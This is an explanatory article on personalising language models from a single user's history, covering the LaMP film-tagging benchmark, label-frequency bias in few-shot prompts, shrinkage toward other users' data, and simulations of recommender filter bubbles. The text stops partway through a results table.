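# Personalising AI from one user's history: skewed predictions, filter bubbles and the use of other users' examples

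## How a system is personalised from one user's history

Personalising a language model means adapting its output to the individual user. An ordinary language model writes text by computing p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), the probability of each next word given the words before it. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) represent the user as Uᵢ, so that a personalised model computes p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ). Two people who type the same request can therefore get different answers.

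Most of the system's information about a user comes from that person's history, such as the films they tagged, the reviews they wrote and the chats they had. This works well as long as the history is a fair sample of what the person will want next. If it is narrow, the model may keep predicting what the user chose before and leave out options the user would have liked. Kirk and colleagues list this feedback loop, which amplifies a person's existing preferences, among the risks of personalisation. One proposed correction is to also give the model examples from other users.

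Film tagging is a useful running example. People on the website MovieLens tag films in different ways. A film about a surveillance state on Mars could reasonably be tagged "sci-fi", "dystopia" or "social commentary". The plot alone is not enough to predict which of these a given person will pick, but adding the person's earlier tags might be. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on this task. The model is given a film's description and one user's earlier tags, and must pick which of 15 tags that user gave the film.

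### From stored history to answer

The system stores the history as pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ), where each x is a film description and each y is the user's tag for it. When a new film arrives, a retrieval program searches the pairs for the k most relevant ones. Salemi and colleagues tried BM25, which scores items by the words they share with the query, and Contriever, a neural network that compares meanings. They also tried simply taking the most recent items. Next, the system writes each selected pair out as a sentence giving the description and the tag, strings the sentences together, and puts the new question at the end. With Pᵤ for the history and R for the retrieval program:

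prompt = f(x, R(q(x), Pᵤ, k))

Here q turns the new film x into a search query and f assembles the prompt. The model then outputs a tag. The model itself does not change, so it can process another user's request next, with different sentences in front of it.

In 2023, prompts had little room for a user's history. The small model that Salemi and colleagues trained took 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and they set aside 256 of these for the new film. That left 64 tokens for each of four retrieved items, and if an item was too long, they cut the description and kept the tag. Prompts can now be much longer, so a whole history often fits. But long prompts still cost money, and most of a history has little to do with the new film.

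A user profile is a summary of the history in a few lines about the person, usually written by another model. (Papers on LaMP often use "profile" to mean the full history.) Some systems use both the history and a summary. For example, the film-tagging prompt in *Personalize Your LLM* (2025) contains the user's history, followed by a sentence in which a model has inferred what the user prefers.

Chat assistants can personalise their replies using a user's conversations. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy organisation, distinguishes short-term conversation history from long-term memory. Conversation history is earlier text from the same chat, which the software adds to each new message without showing the user. Memory lasts across chats, because the assistant saves facts or summaries and retrieves them when they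 seem relevant. The guide also describes user modelling, in which software compresses a person's behaviour into a string of numbers that the user can't easily read or correct, as they could a saved sentence.

### A trained module for each user

The alternative is to change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, here one person's history. Fine-tuning a whole model for every user would be far too expensive, so researchers usually train a small add-on instead. In the common method, LoRA, the original weights W stay fixed and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, which are separate for each user. The model then computes with W + BA.

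*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared such modules with retrieval from the same histories. On unseen text by 50 authors, the module raised the model's log-probability per token by 0.473, against 0.060 for retrieval. This means the model gave each token the author wrote about 60% more probability on average with the module, and about 6% more with retrieval. The module's gain in style almost disappeared on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The module was also much less accurate when the histories lacked the answer. Asked about facts that the histories of 50 invented users never mentioned, retrieval correctly reported their absence 99.0% of the time and the module 8.7%. The module's score rose to 53.3% when it was instructed to say if an answer was unknown, an instruction the retrieval system had from the start. Retrieval's high score partly reflects how often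 it reported facts as absent, since it found only 35.3% of the facts that were in the histories.

Salemi and colleagues chose prompts over modules because storing and serving a separate module for each of millions of users is expensive. Modules also have a cold start problem, because a person with five tagged films gives a module almost nothing to learn from. According to Sampson and Bogen, companies mostly fine-tune for a field or a group of customers and rarely for one individual.

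### Memory in current assistants

Anthropic's assistant Claude has memory on by default for Free, Pro and Max plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise customers, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can edit or delete single topics, pause memory, wipe it, or open an incognito chat that is not saved to memory. Claude does not store health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, as Anthropic announced in August 2026 in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. This default is relevant to filter bubbles because people who worry about them most often have politics in mind.

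Google's Gemini refers to a user's past chats by default, but users can turn this off. A separate, optional feature draws on records from Gmail, Photos, YouTube or Search, and users choose which apps to include. They can also turn this personalisation off for a single chat.

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps, depending on the plan and region. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that users can turn memory off, correct or delete items, and start a temporary chat without personalisation, but it does not state whether memory is on by default for personal accounts. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. All three companies list only the user's own material as sources.

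### The LaMP benchmark

LaMP has seven tasks, all built from real people's records. The history lengths below are averages for the version of the benchmark that tests models on new users.

| Task | Data | Average history | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick which of two papers an author cited | Citation Network Dataset | 91 papers | Accuracy |
| Tag a film | MovieLens | 159 films | Accuracy, F1 |
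| Predict a star rating from a review | Amazon reviews | 188 reviews | Mean absolute error, root mean squared error |
| Write a news headline | HuffPost | 287 articles | ROUGE |
| Write a paper's title | Citation Network Dataset | 90 papers | ROUGE |
| Write an email's subject line | Avocado email collection | 81 emails | ROUGE |
| Paraphrase a tweet in the user's style | Sentiment140 | 18 tweets | ROUGE |

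ROUGE counts the words or word sequences that the model's text shares with what the person wrote. The second task, LaMP-2, was news categorisation before film tagging replaced it, so the name refers to different tasks in different papers.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. F1 is computed for one tag at a time from precision (the share of the model's uses of the tag that are correct) and recall (the share of films with the tag that the model finds): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Accuracy and average F1 can differ widely when a model overuses one label. Suppose 60 of 100 films carry the tag "comedy" and a model answers "comedy" every time. Its accuracy is 0.60. Its F1 is 0.75 for comedy and zero for the other 14 tags, an average of 0.05. For star ratings, mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and true number of stars. Root mean squared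 error is the square root of the average squared distance, so large misses affect it more.

Salemi and colleagues reported these film-tagging scores for FlanT5-base, a small model that they had trained on the task:

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.468 | 0.435 |
| One random item from any user | 0.442 | 0.403 |
| One random item from the user's own history | 0.497 | 0.459 |
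| The most relevant own item (Contriever) | 0.536 | 0.506 |
| Four relevant own items | 0.556 | 0.519 |
| Sixteen own items, which the model encodes separately | 0.642 | 0.607 |

Using a user's own history improves results, especially when the items chosen from it are relevant. Using an item from a random other user made results slightly worse, though it improved them slightly (0.513 against 0.506) in the benchmark's other version, which splits the data by date. Methods designed to add other users' data choose it more carefully.

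Adding a user's history did not improve every result. GPT-3.5, which had no training on the tasks, improved from 0.408 to 0.508 on film tags with the history, but both it and FlanT5-XXL paraphrased tweets slightly worse. On star ratings, GPT-3.5's mean absolute error fell from 0.706 to 0.620 while its root mean squared error rose from 0.972 to 1.049, which means it was closer on average but made more large errors.

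These models are long out of date, but the benchmark is still in use. *Less Is Personal* (2026) runs it with the model Qwen3.5-9B, and *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) calls it the standard testbed for personalisation through the prompt. The test sets are not public, so the second paper reports scores on the released evaluation set, and these are not exactly comparable with the 2023 scores.

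Salemi and colleagues built LaMP's data in a way that limits what it can show about narrow histories. They kept only the 15 most frequent of more than a thousand tags, dropped film taggers with fewer than five films, and dropped reviewers with fewer than 100 reviews, so real cold starts are scarce. In the new-user version of film tagging, they randomly picked films from each person's record to predict and used the rest as the history. The history and the test therefore contain roughly the same mix of tags, and a model that leans towards the user's favourite tag will often be right. The version split by date, with older films as history and newer ones as the test, is fairer because tastes have had time to change. Both versions score predictions against what the person did, not what they might have liked if offered it.

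### Predicting from other people's records

Recommender systems were using other people's data long before language models. Collaborative filtering predicts one person's choices from the choices of people with similar records. A textbook version estimates how user u will rate film i as

r̄ᵤ + Σᵥ s(u,v) × (rᵥᵢ − r̄ᵥ) / Σᵥ |s(u,v)|

where r̄ᵤ is the user's average rating, v runs over other users who have rated the film, and s(u,v) measures how similarly u and v have rated other films. Say Ana's average is 3.5 stars. One person with similarity 0.9 rated the film a star above their own average, and another with similarity 0.3 rated it a star below. The correction is (0.9 − 0.3) / 1.2 = 0.5, and the prediction is 4 stars.

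The formula does not use the film's content. A system that has only Ana's record must compare the new film with her earlier ones, and if she has tagged only thrillers, it has no basis for suggesting a documentary. Collaborative filtering can suggest one if people whose records include the same thrillers also loved that documentary. It still needs some record of Ana to find those people, so cold start is a problem here too. Kirk and colleagues also object that borrowing from similar users can amount to profiling, in which the system categorises a person without consent.

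### Pariser's claim and the three things called a filter bubble

The internet activist Eli Pariser popularised the phrase "filter bubble" with his 2011 book of that name. In The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), an interview, he defined it as the "personal universe of information" that filters on Google, Facebook and other sites build for each user. He complained that what people are likely to click on differs from what they need to know, and that the filtering is mostly invisible. He told WNYC Studios, the radio producer, about two people who searched for "BP" during the oil spill. One saw news of the spill and the other saw stock tips. This example shows that results can differ between people, but not that either person's results had narrowed.

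Pariser argued that Netflix's recommendations were conservative because they relied on root mean squared error. He wrongly described the measure as an algorithm for the distance between films, but his point holds. If a viewer is equally likely to rate a film five or one, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is three. The film therefore ranks below one that is sure to get a four, and the viewer never gets the chance of a five.

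The wider filter bubble thesis was so loosely defined that researchers tested different things under the same name. *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (2022), a review of the research, argues that this ambiguity is why results conflict and rarely generalise. The thesis includes at least three claims that should be considered separately.

The narrowest claim about filter bubbles is that a system's output contains fewer distinct tags, films or sources. Researchers can measure this by running the system, without human participants. A stronger claim is that a person sees less variety overall, which also depends on everything else they watch and read. For example, an assistant may suggest only thrillers to someone who gets documentaries from friends. The strongest claim is that a person's views change. Testing it requires measuring opinions, preferably against a comparison group that used a different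 system.

Clicks could shape recommendations, recommendations could shape beliefs, and beliefs could shape the next clicks, forming a loop. An article in Tech Policy Press concludes that researchers have demonstrated each link somewhere, but that the effects tend to be small or depend on context, and that studies measure the links too differently to be combined as evidence for the whole loop. LaMP scores are evidence only about what a system offers, because no user sees the predictions.

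## Why a prompt built from one history skews a classification

A user's tagged films show a language model what sort of film the person gives each tag and how often they have used it. The frequencies can mislead the model. If eight of the ten films in a prompt carry the tag "sci-fi", the model becomes more likely to answer "sci-fi" whatever the new film is about.

Bayes' rule describes the effect:

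p(tag | description, user) ∝ p(tag | user) × p(description | tag)

The prior, p(tag | user), is how likely this user is to give a film each tag, before the film's description is taken into account. The likelihood, p(description | tag), measures how well the description fits each tag. Multiplying the two for every tag and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the probability of each tag for this film. The classification is skewed when the prior is wrong for the films being classified and strong enough to outweigh the description. Nobody programs this rule into a language model, but in experiments the labels in a prompt affect the answers much as a prior would.

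### Labels in the prompt act as a prior

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples before a new question, as the film-tagging prompt does. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four sentences labelled positive or negative, followed by a new sentence to label. When one label was more common among the four, the model mostly predicted that label, although the test sentences were half positive and half negative. They called this majority-label bias. They also found a recency bias. With three positive examples followed by one negative, the model predicted "negative" almost 90% of the time. Changing only the order of the examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

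The model could still distinguish positive sentences from negative ones. With one prompt, it labelled too many sentences positive at the usual cut-off of 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. The examples had mainly shifted all the probabilities in one direction, as a wrong prior would.

Later models have the same bias. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether photographs of skin lesions showed cancer. As the share of examples labelled malignant increased, with the total number held constant, the share of malignant predictions rose almost linearly. The models also learned separate rates for patients with different ranges of skin tones. When malignant examples were more common in one group, the models predicted cancer more often for new patients in that group, and the gap between groups reached 30 percentage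 points.

The skew can grow much faster as the labels near unanimity. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight short descriptions of animals and asked them to label a ninth, which described a dog. Qwen3-8B was right 86% of the time when the examples were half "cat" and half "dog", 42% when seven were "cat", and never when all eight were. Omitting a label from the examples also lowered its probability. With four possible animals, the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.82 when all four appeared in the examples and 0.41 when "dog" was missing. This could be a problem for users whose history lacks a tag they would now want. But the models were small, and most had not been trained to follow instructions. In one model that had, chat formatting reduced the gap to 18 points.

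How far a prompt skews a classification also depends on which answer the model already favours. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama-3.1-8B to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. With three "yes" examples and one "no", it accepted 86.0% of answers on one dataset, where human judges accepted 56.5%. With one "yes" and three "no", it accepted 58.0%, close to the human rate. They suggest that the model already favoured accepting, so the "no" examples first had to offset that bias. They tested only one set of examples for each uneven ratio, and the mostly-"yes" set also had a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If they are right, a history that is 80% sci-fi could badly skew a model that already favours sci-fi, while one that is 80% drama might hardly affect it.

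In personalisation, *Understanding the Role of User Profile* (2024) similarly found that a user's past responses contributed more than the past inputs, and that pairing each response with its correct input was not always essential. One would expect this if a model mostly picks up which answers a person tends to give. However, records near the beginning of the prompt contributed most, the opposite of the recency bias in GPT-3.

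### How strongly models weigh the examples

Coin flips are a cleaner test, because the correct answer is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose someone starts out with beliefs worth a heads and b tails, as if they had already seen that many flips. After k heads in n real flips, their estimate of the chance of heads should be

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The imaginary flips are called pseudo-observations. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), models' predictions broadly followed this rule, except that older flips counted for less and the initial predictions favoured heads too much. A sentence stating how biased the coin was had little effect on models without instruction training, although example flips did change their predictions. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, did somewhat better. So adding a line such as "this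 user's tastes are broader than the list suggests" may not be enough to offset a skewed list.

Larger models do not clearly solve the problem. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found less majority-label bias in larger and instruction-tuned models when they labelled sentences as positive or negative. But in *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models up to 100 coin flips and found that small models' estimates stayed too close to 50%, while those of larger models often went too far towards 0 or 100%. The results may differ because a sentence contains evidence about its own label, which a better model can use, whereas the only evidence about a coin flip is the record of earlier flips.

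Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, tested newer models with long, lopsided histories. The models judged whether each step in a piece of reasoning was correct, using prompts that held between 128 and 1,024 earlier judgements, of which 66% to 95% were "correct". Most test steps were also correct, so the researchers used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of incorrect steps rejected. Always answering "correct" scores 50% on this measure. Four language models averaged 59.9%. The average rose to 74.4% when the researchers used the same language models only to convert each record into numbers and left the prediction to a separate model trained on tables of data.

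In one task, Qwen3.5-27B caught 42 of 104 incorrect steps by itself and 93 with the separate predictor. Both methods had the same 689 examples, so the history contained useful evidence that the prompted model failed to use. Mo and colleagues did not repeat the test with balanced histories, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from majority-label bias.

### Retrieval can make the examples more uniform

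Retrieval picks the items most similar to the new one, so the model does not see a random sample of the history. Suppose the new film is a romantic comedy set on a space station. The search returns four other films set in space, most of which the user probably tagged sci-fi. All four may carry the same tag, even if the full history contains several.

*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) examined this with five examples per prompt on nine classification datasets. For a positive sentence, the search tended to return only positive examples. This usually helped, because similar items often share a label, and retrieval beat random selection on all four models tested. When the researchers chose examples only from the wrong classes, accuracy fell, and it fell further when those examples were similar to the new item than when they were random. Retrieval should therefore help most with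 a user's typical films and do most harm with exceptions such as the comedy in space.

Similarity also doesn't show whether a record reveals much about the person. Nearly everyone tags *Star Wars* "sci-fi", so that tag reveals little about the user who chose it. *Less Is Personal* tests for this by swapping one of the user's records for another person's record on similar content. If the prediction is just as good after the swap, the record was useful for its topic and contained little about the user.

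Retrieval also makes a general correction harder, because each new film brings a different set of examples and so a different prior. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that estimating the prior separately for every query can require too much computation to be practical, while ignoring the differences reduces accuracy.

### Balancing the labels

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. They replaced the new sentence with "N/A", which contains no evidence either way, and recorded the model's answer. With one prompt, the model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A", when it should have given 50%. For real sentences, they divided each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and chose the label with the largest result. This improved average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. It worked less well on Liu's animals,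 where 40 points of the gap remained.

A simpler approach is class-balanced prompting, which includes the same number of examples for every label. Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, compared it with randomly chosen examples, keeping the total number equal. One of their datasets sorts tweets by emotion, and only 9% of its tweets are labelled "optimism". Balancing the examples, in random order, changed the F1 for optimism as follows:

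| Model | Random examples | Balanced examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.568 | 0.618 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.439 | 0.497 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.619 | 0.628 |

Putting the optimism examples in a block at the end raised the scores slightly more, to 0.633, 0.505 and 0.637. The largest model also had the smallest average gain across all the datasets.

*Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (2023) found that some imbalance among the labels in a prompt can be desirable, and Xu and colleagues recommend matching the label proportions in the prompt to those in the cases to be predicted. For a single user, the proportions in those cases are unknown. A prompt with one example of each tag would be a poor fit for someone who really does tag most films "sci-fi". Contextual calibration has the same drawback, because it removes the effect of label frequencies whether or not they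 reflect the person's taste. A system needs to estimate what the user will choose, and other users' records can improve that estimate.

### The same skew with ten films and with a hundred

Suppose a user has tagged ten films, eight as sci-fi, one as comedy and one as drama. Across the community, the shares are 0.3 sci-fi, 0.4 comedy and 0.3 drama. The likelihood of a new film's description is 0.2 under sci-fi, 0.5 under comedy and 0.3 under drama, so the description fits comedy best.

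With only the user's own shares, the products are 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for sci-fi, 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for comedy and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for drama. They add up to 0.24, so sci-fi gets 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.67, far more than either of the other genres.

Now add the community as ten pseudo-observations: three sci-fi, four comedy and three drama. The user has 11, 5 and 4 out of 20, or shares of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. Comedy now wins narrowly. But if the user had tagged a hundred films in the same proportions, the same ten pseudo-observations would barely matter:

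| Source of the prior | Sci-fi share | Comedy share | Drama share | Probability of sci-fi | Probability of comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 own films | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Community only | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 10 own films + 10 from the community | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 100 own films + 10 from the community | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

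Shrinkage, also called partial pooling, moves the user's tag shares towards the community's, by a lot when the history is short and by little when it is long. Short histories need more correction because they are often lopsided by chance. Someone who would tag 55% of films "sci-fi" in the long run will give that tag to eight or more films out of ten about one time in ten, but almost never to 80 out of 100. Even with ten films, chance is a poor explanation for a very large gap, since someone with the community's 30% share would tag eight or more "sci-fi" only about once in 630 tries.

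### How much to borrow from the group

With n films of the user's own and m pseudo-observations, the mixed estimate is

estimate = w × own share + (1 − w) × community share, where w = n / (n + m)

The best m depends on how much people differ. It equals σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of a single observation around a person's true share and τ² is the variance of the true shares across people. If everyone had nearly the same taste, τ² would be very small, m would be very large, and the system should mostly use the community's shares. In the film example, choosing m = 10 amounts to assuming that people's true sci-fi shares have a standard deviation of about 0.14 around 0.30. If the standard deviation were 0.25, m would be about 2.4, and sci-fi would win even with ten films, by 0.54 to 0.30. The number of community examples should therefore be estimated from data on many users. A similar choice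 arises in LoGo, which adds a memory shared across users to each person's own.

Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, write the general problem as θᵣ = θ₀ + δᵣ. Here θ₀ is what everyone shares and δᵣ is how far one person departs from it. Giving everyone the same model sets every δᵣ to zero, and giving everyone a separate model leaves δᵣ unrestricted. Partial pooling lies in between, and the price is a trade-off between bias and variance. For a user whose true share is θ, in a community with share μ, the expected squared error of the mixed estimate is

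w² × θ(1 − θ)/n + (1 − w)² × (θ − μ)²

The left-hand term is variance, the error from having few films. The right-hand term is squared bias, the error from pulling an unusual person towards the average. Borrowing more reduces the variance and increases the bias.

The table below gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, of the estimated sci-fi share for three people. The community's share is 30% and m is 10. The first two people have representative histories. The third would choose sci-fi half the time, but 80% of the films that enter their history are sci-fi.

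| Person | Films | Own history only | With community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose sci-fi 40% of the time | 10 | 15.5 | 9.2 |
| Would choose sci-fi 40% of the time | 100 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Would choose sci-fi 80% of the time | 10 | 12.6 | 25.8 |
| Would choose sci-fi 80% of the time | 100 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Would choose 50%, history records 80% | 10 | 32.6 | 8.1 |
| Would choose 50%, history records 80% | 100 | 30.3 | 25.7 |

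Borrowing other users' examples helps a person with fairly ordinary taste, mostly while that person's history is short. For a real sci-fi fan, it doubles the error when the history contains ten films and still does slight harm at a hundred.

### A long history can still be unrepresentative

Collecting more films does not solve the third person's problem. With only their own history, the error is 32.6 points after ten films and still 30.3 after a hundred. Community data helps at first, because the community's share happens to lie on the same side of the recorded share as the true share does. But shrinkage gives more weight to a person's own history as it grows, so this correction fades.

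Correcting it requires a model of how the history came about. Suppose a streaming service filled this person's home page with sci-fi, so that a sci-fi film they would have chosen anyway was four times as likely to enter the history as a comedy or a drama. The true shares are then proportional to

recorded share / relative chance of being recorded

For sci-fi that is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2, and for comedy and drama it is 0.1 each. Rescaled to sum to 1, the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the new film is classified as a comedy, by 0.42 to 0.33. The calculation works equally well for ten films or ten thousand, apart from chance error in the recorded shares.

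The service cannot work out the factor of four from the person's tags, because a keen sci-fi fan with a neutral home page would produce the same history. It would need to know which films it showed the person and which they passed over, or to show some films at random and see which they chose. It cannot get the factor from other users' tags either, and if the same home page steered everyone towards sci-fi, the community shares would be distorted too.

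Real histories are likely to have this problem. Bi and colleagues describe users' histories as "sparse and selective" and note that people's feedback depends on what the system showed them earlier. They also warn that partial pooling alone does not correct for confounding, where an outside factor, such as the home page, influences the data. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) notes that a person's missing ratings for films or products are not random, and that filling them in without information about the user favours whatever is popular. Replacing a suspect history with community averages could therefore skew predictions towards popular items instead.

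A long history may also contain less information than its length suggests. Mo and colleagues' separate predictor was 60.3% accurate when given 16 records, 64.8% when given the same 16 repeated eight times, and 80.7% when given 128 different ones. A hundred films from one franchise are closer to repeated records than to a hundred independent choices. The formula for w counts every film in full, so it would give such a history too much weight.

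### When the skew is a real preference

A lopsided history is sometimes accurate. Suppose a user who has tagged ten films will go on tagging 80% of films "sci-fi", 10% "comedy" and 10% "drama". For films with the description in the example, this user would choose "sci-fi" 67% of the time and "comedy" 21%. Adding ten pseudo-observations changes the system's answer from sci-fi to comedy, so its accuracy on these films drops from 67% to 21%. If m = 10 is the right value for the population, comedy is still the better answer on average across everyone with this history, but predictions are worse for the users whose history is accurate.

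When data from poorly matched sources makes predictions worse, Bi and colleagues call it negative transfer. They caution that tuning for average accuracy can hide errors for a small group, and people with unusual tastes are such a group. Borrowing examples from similar users should reduce the harm, because the average for other sci-fi fans is closer to this person's shares. But a system that uses a skewed history to find similar users may select people with the same skew, whose examples would reinforce it.

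Even a perfectly accurate prior can produce narrow output. Given a hundred films with this description, the sci-fi fan would tag about 67 "sci-fi", 21 "comedy" and 12 "drama". A classifier that always picks the most probable tag is right as often as possible, but it labels all hundred films "sci-fi". Better estimates of the person's taste would not change this. To vary its output, the system would have to offer more than one tag per film, or sometimes choose a less likely tag and make more errors.

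## Simulations and offline studies of recommender systems

Unlike a classifier that always picks the most probable tag, a recommender system can compound its mistakes, because what it shows affects the data it uses for later predictions. The system predicts from past clicks what the user will choose, shows the items with the highest predictions, adds the user's clicks on them to the record, and predicts again. Items it never shows get no clicks, even if the user would have liked them.

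Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, imagines a Netflix viewer who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. Suppose the service shows only romance, and the viewer watches another 100 films from its lists. The record becomes 170 romance films and 30 action films, or 85% romance, although the viewer's taste may not have changed.

Researchers study this problem by simulating the loop for many rounds with invented users, or by testing systems offline on real users' records. In an offline study, they hide part of each record and check whether a system can recommend the hidden items from the rest. Offline studies use real choices, but they usually cover only one round of the loop, and nobody sees the recommendations.

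### A model in which clicks change interests

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in item a at step t as a number, μₜ(a), which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. At each step the system shows a few items, and the user clicks on each one with probability

φ(μ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

An interest of 0 gives a click half the time, and an interest of 1 gives a click 73% of the time. Interest in the items shown then changes:

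- after a click, μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) + δ(a)
- without a click, μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) − δ(a)

Because the step size δ(a) is fixed for each item, the average change in interest per showing is δ(a) × (2φ(μ) − 1). If δ is 0.01 and interest starts at 1, interest rises by about 0.0046 per showing, which makes the next click slightly more likely. If interest starts at −1, it falls by the same amount. Repeated showings therefore turn mild likes and dislikes into strong ones.

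Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate when their distance from the starting values,

‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = √(Σₐ (μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))²),

grows beyond every limit. They proved that this happens under mild conditions if the system keeps showing an item forever. It is enough that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and of falling when it is below. Interest may still come back after such an excursion. It runs off for good if the steps are also bounded in size and, at both extremes, the average change pushes it further out by at least some fixed amount.

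They then simulated 100 items, shown five at a time, for 5,000 steps, and compared five systems, including one that chose at random and an "oracle" that was given the user's exact interests. Every system except the random one quickly settled on five items, and the user's strongest interests narrowed to the same five. Random choice also pushed interests towards extremes, but much more slowly. In this model, the user's own reactions cause the drift, and the recommender mainly affects its speed.

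Accurate predictions made the drift faster. Adding a little random noise to the oracle sped up the drift further, because the noise uncovered items with larger step sizes, but a lot of noise slowed the drift down. A steady supply of new items could stop the drift in systems that explored them, but not in the oracle.

All this depends on the assumption that clicking on an item makes a person like it more. In a simpler version of the model without randomness, interest follows μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially. If k is between −2 and 0, it settles at −b/k, however often the item appears. Someone who gets tired of thrillers after watching several would be closer to the second case.

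Jiang and colleagues drew each item's δ from between −0.01 and 0.01, so in their simulation a click raises interest in about half the items and lowers it in the rest. They state that interest in every item must go to infinity, but by their formula the average change pulls interest in items with a negative δ back towards zero. The runaway interests come from items with a positive δ.

The model also has only one user and treats items as independent. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) argues that this is inconsistent with how collaborative filtering works. We therefore can't use the model to test whether other people's records would slow the drift.

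### A model in which tastes never change

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, made the opposite assumption. Their 100 simulated users have fixed tastes and choose one item per round, while ten new items arrive each round. A user picks the item with the highest value of

n^(−0.8) × P

where n is the item's position in the list and P is how good it looks to the user. An item in tenth place has to look more than six times as good as the item in first place to win.

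Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users became by pairing each user with the one the system considered most similar. For each pair, they divided the number of items both users had chosen by the number that either had chosen, and compared the result with that of an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. Systems trained only once made users slightly more alike than the ideal did, and the effect then faded. Systems retrained every round made users more and more alike without making them better off. Users who got less value from the system had generally become more similar to the user they were paired with.

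In this simulation, even randomly paired users became more alike under every system except random recommendation, whereas Pariser worried that each person would end up in a separate universe of information. Users became more alike because list position influences what they choose, while the system treats every choice as evidence of taste. The results held for other formulas for the effect of position. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data, an approach loosely similar to the correction for the streaming home page, made users better off and less alike.

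### What simulated users leave out

Both models produce narrowing, but one assumes that tastes change with every click and the other assumes that they never change. If we saw the same narrowing on a real service, we could not tell from it which assumption was right. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interests are hidden and that a study of real people would need a good proxy for those interests.

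Simulated users also have fewer options than real people. Chaney and colleagues mix new items into the lists to represent things people find elsewhere, but their simulated users cannot hear about a film from a friend, search for something different out of boredom, or cancel their subscription. Under stated assumptions, simulations can show that a feedback loop is enough to cause narrowing, and they can compare designs. Field studies are needed to measure how much real people's exposure or attitudes change.

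The problem also affects offline studies. MovieLens, the source of LaMP's film tags, is a recommendation site that uses collaborative filtering. Chaney and colleagues point out that its data will tend to favour similar systems, because the site's recommendations influenced what people watched and rated.

### When the community is the bubble

Collaborative filtering already uses other people's records, which might help users get out of their bubbles. In *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection*, Tang, Huang and Sang (2025) tested this with real records. They built a network linking each user to every item that user had chosen. The Louvain algorithm then divided the network into communities with many links inside them and few between them, placing each user and each item in exactly one community.

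Their index is the share of a user's top k recommendations that come from the user's own community, averaged over all users:

index = Σᵤ (own-community items in u's top k) / (number of users × k)

On Gowalla, a service where people logged places they visited, 78% of the items in users' histories came from their own community. In the top 20 recommendations of four established systems, the share was about 90%. Some of this reflects real preference, since 81% of the hidden test items also came from the user's own community, but the systems' share was about nine points higher than that.

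The overshoot varied between users. One of the four systems, LightGCN, seems to have exaggerated whichever habit a person already had. Users whose histories were mostly from their own community generally got lists that leaned further towards it, while for users who rarely chose from their own community, its share was about five points lower in their lists than in their histories.

To reduce the overshoot, Tang and colleagues trained a second network to guess each user's and item's community from the recommender's internal representation of them. They trained the recommender to make this guess harder while still predicting choices well. They then blended the corrected scores with the original ones, giving the correction more weight for users whose histories stayed within one community. The results for LightGCN's top 20 were:

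| Data | Precision before | Precision after | Own-community share before | Own-community share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 0.0559 | 0.0571 | 0.909 | 0.886 |
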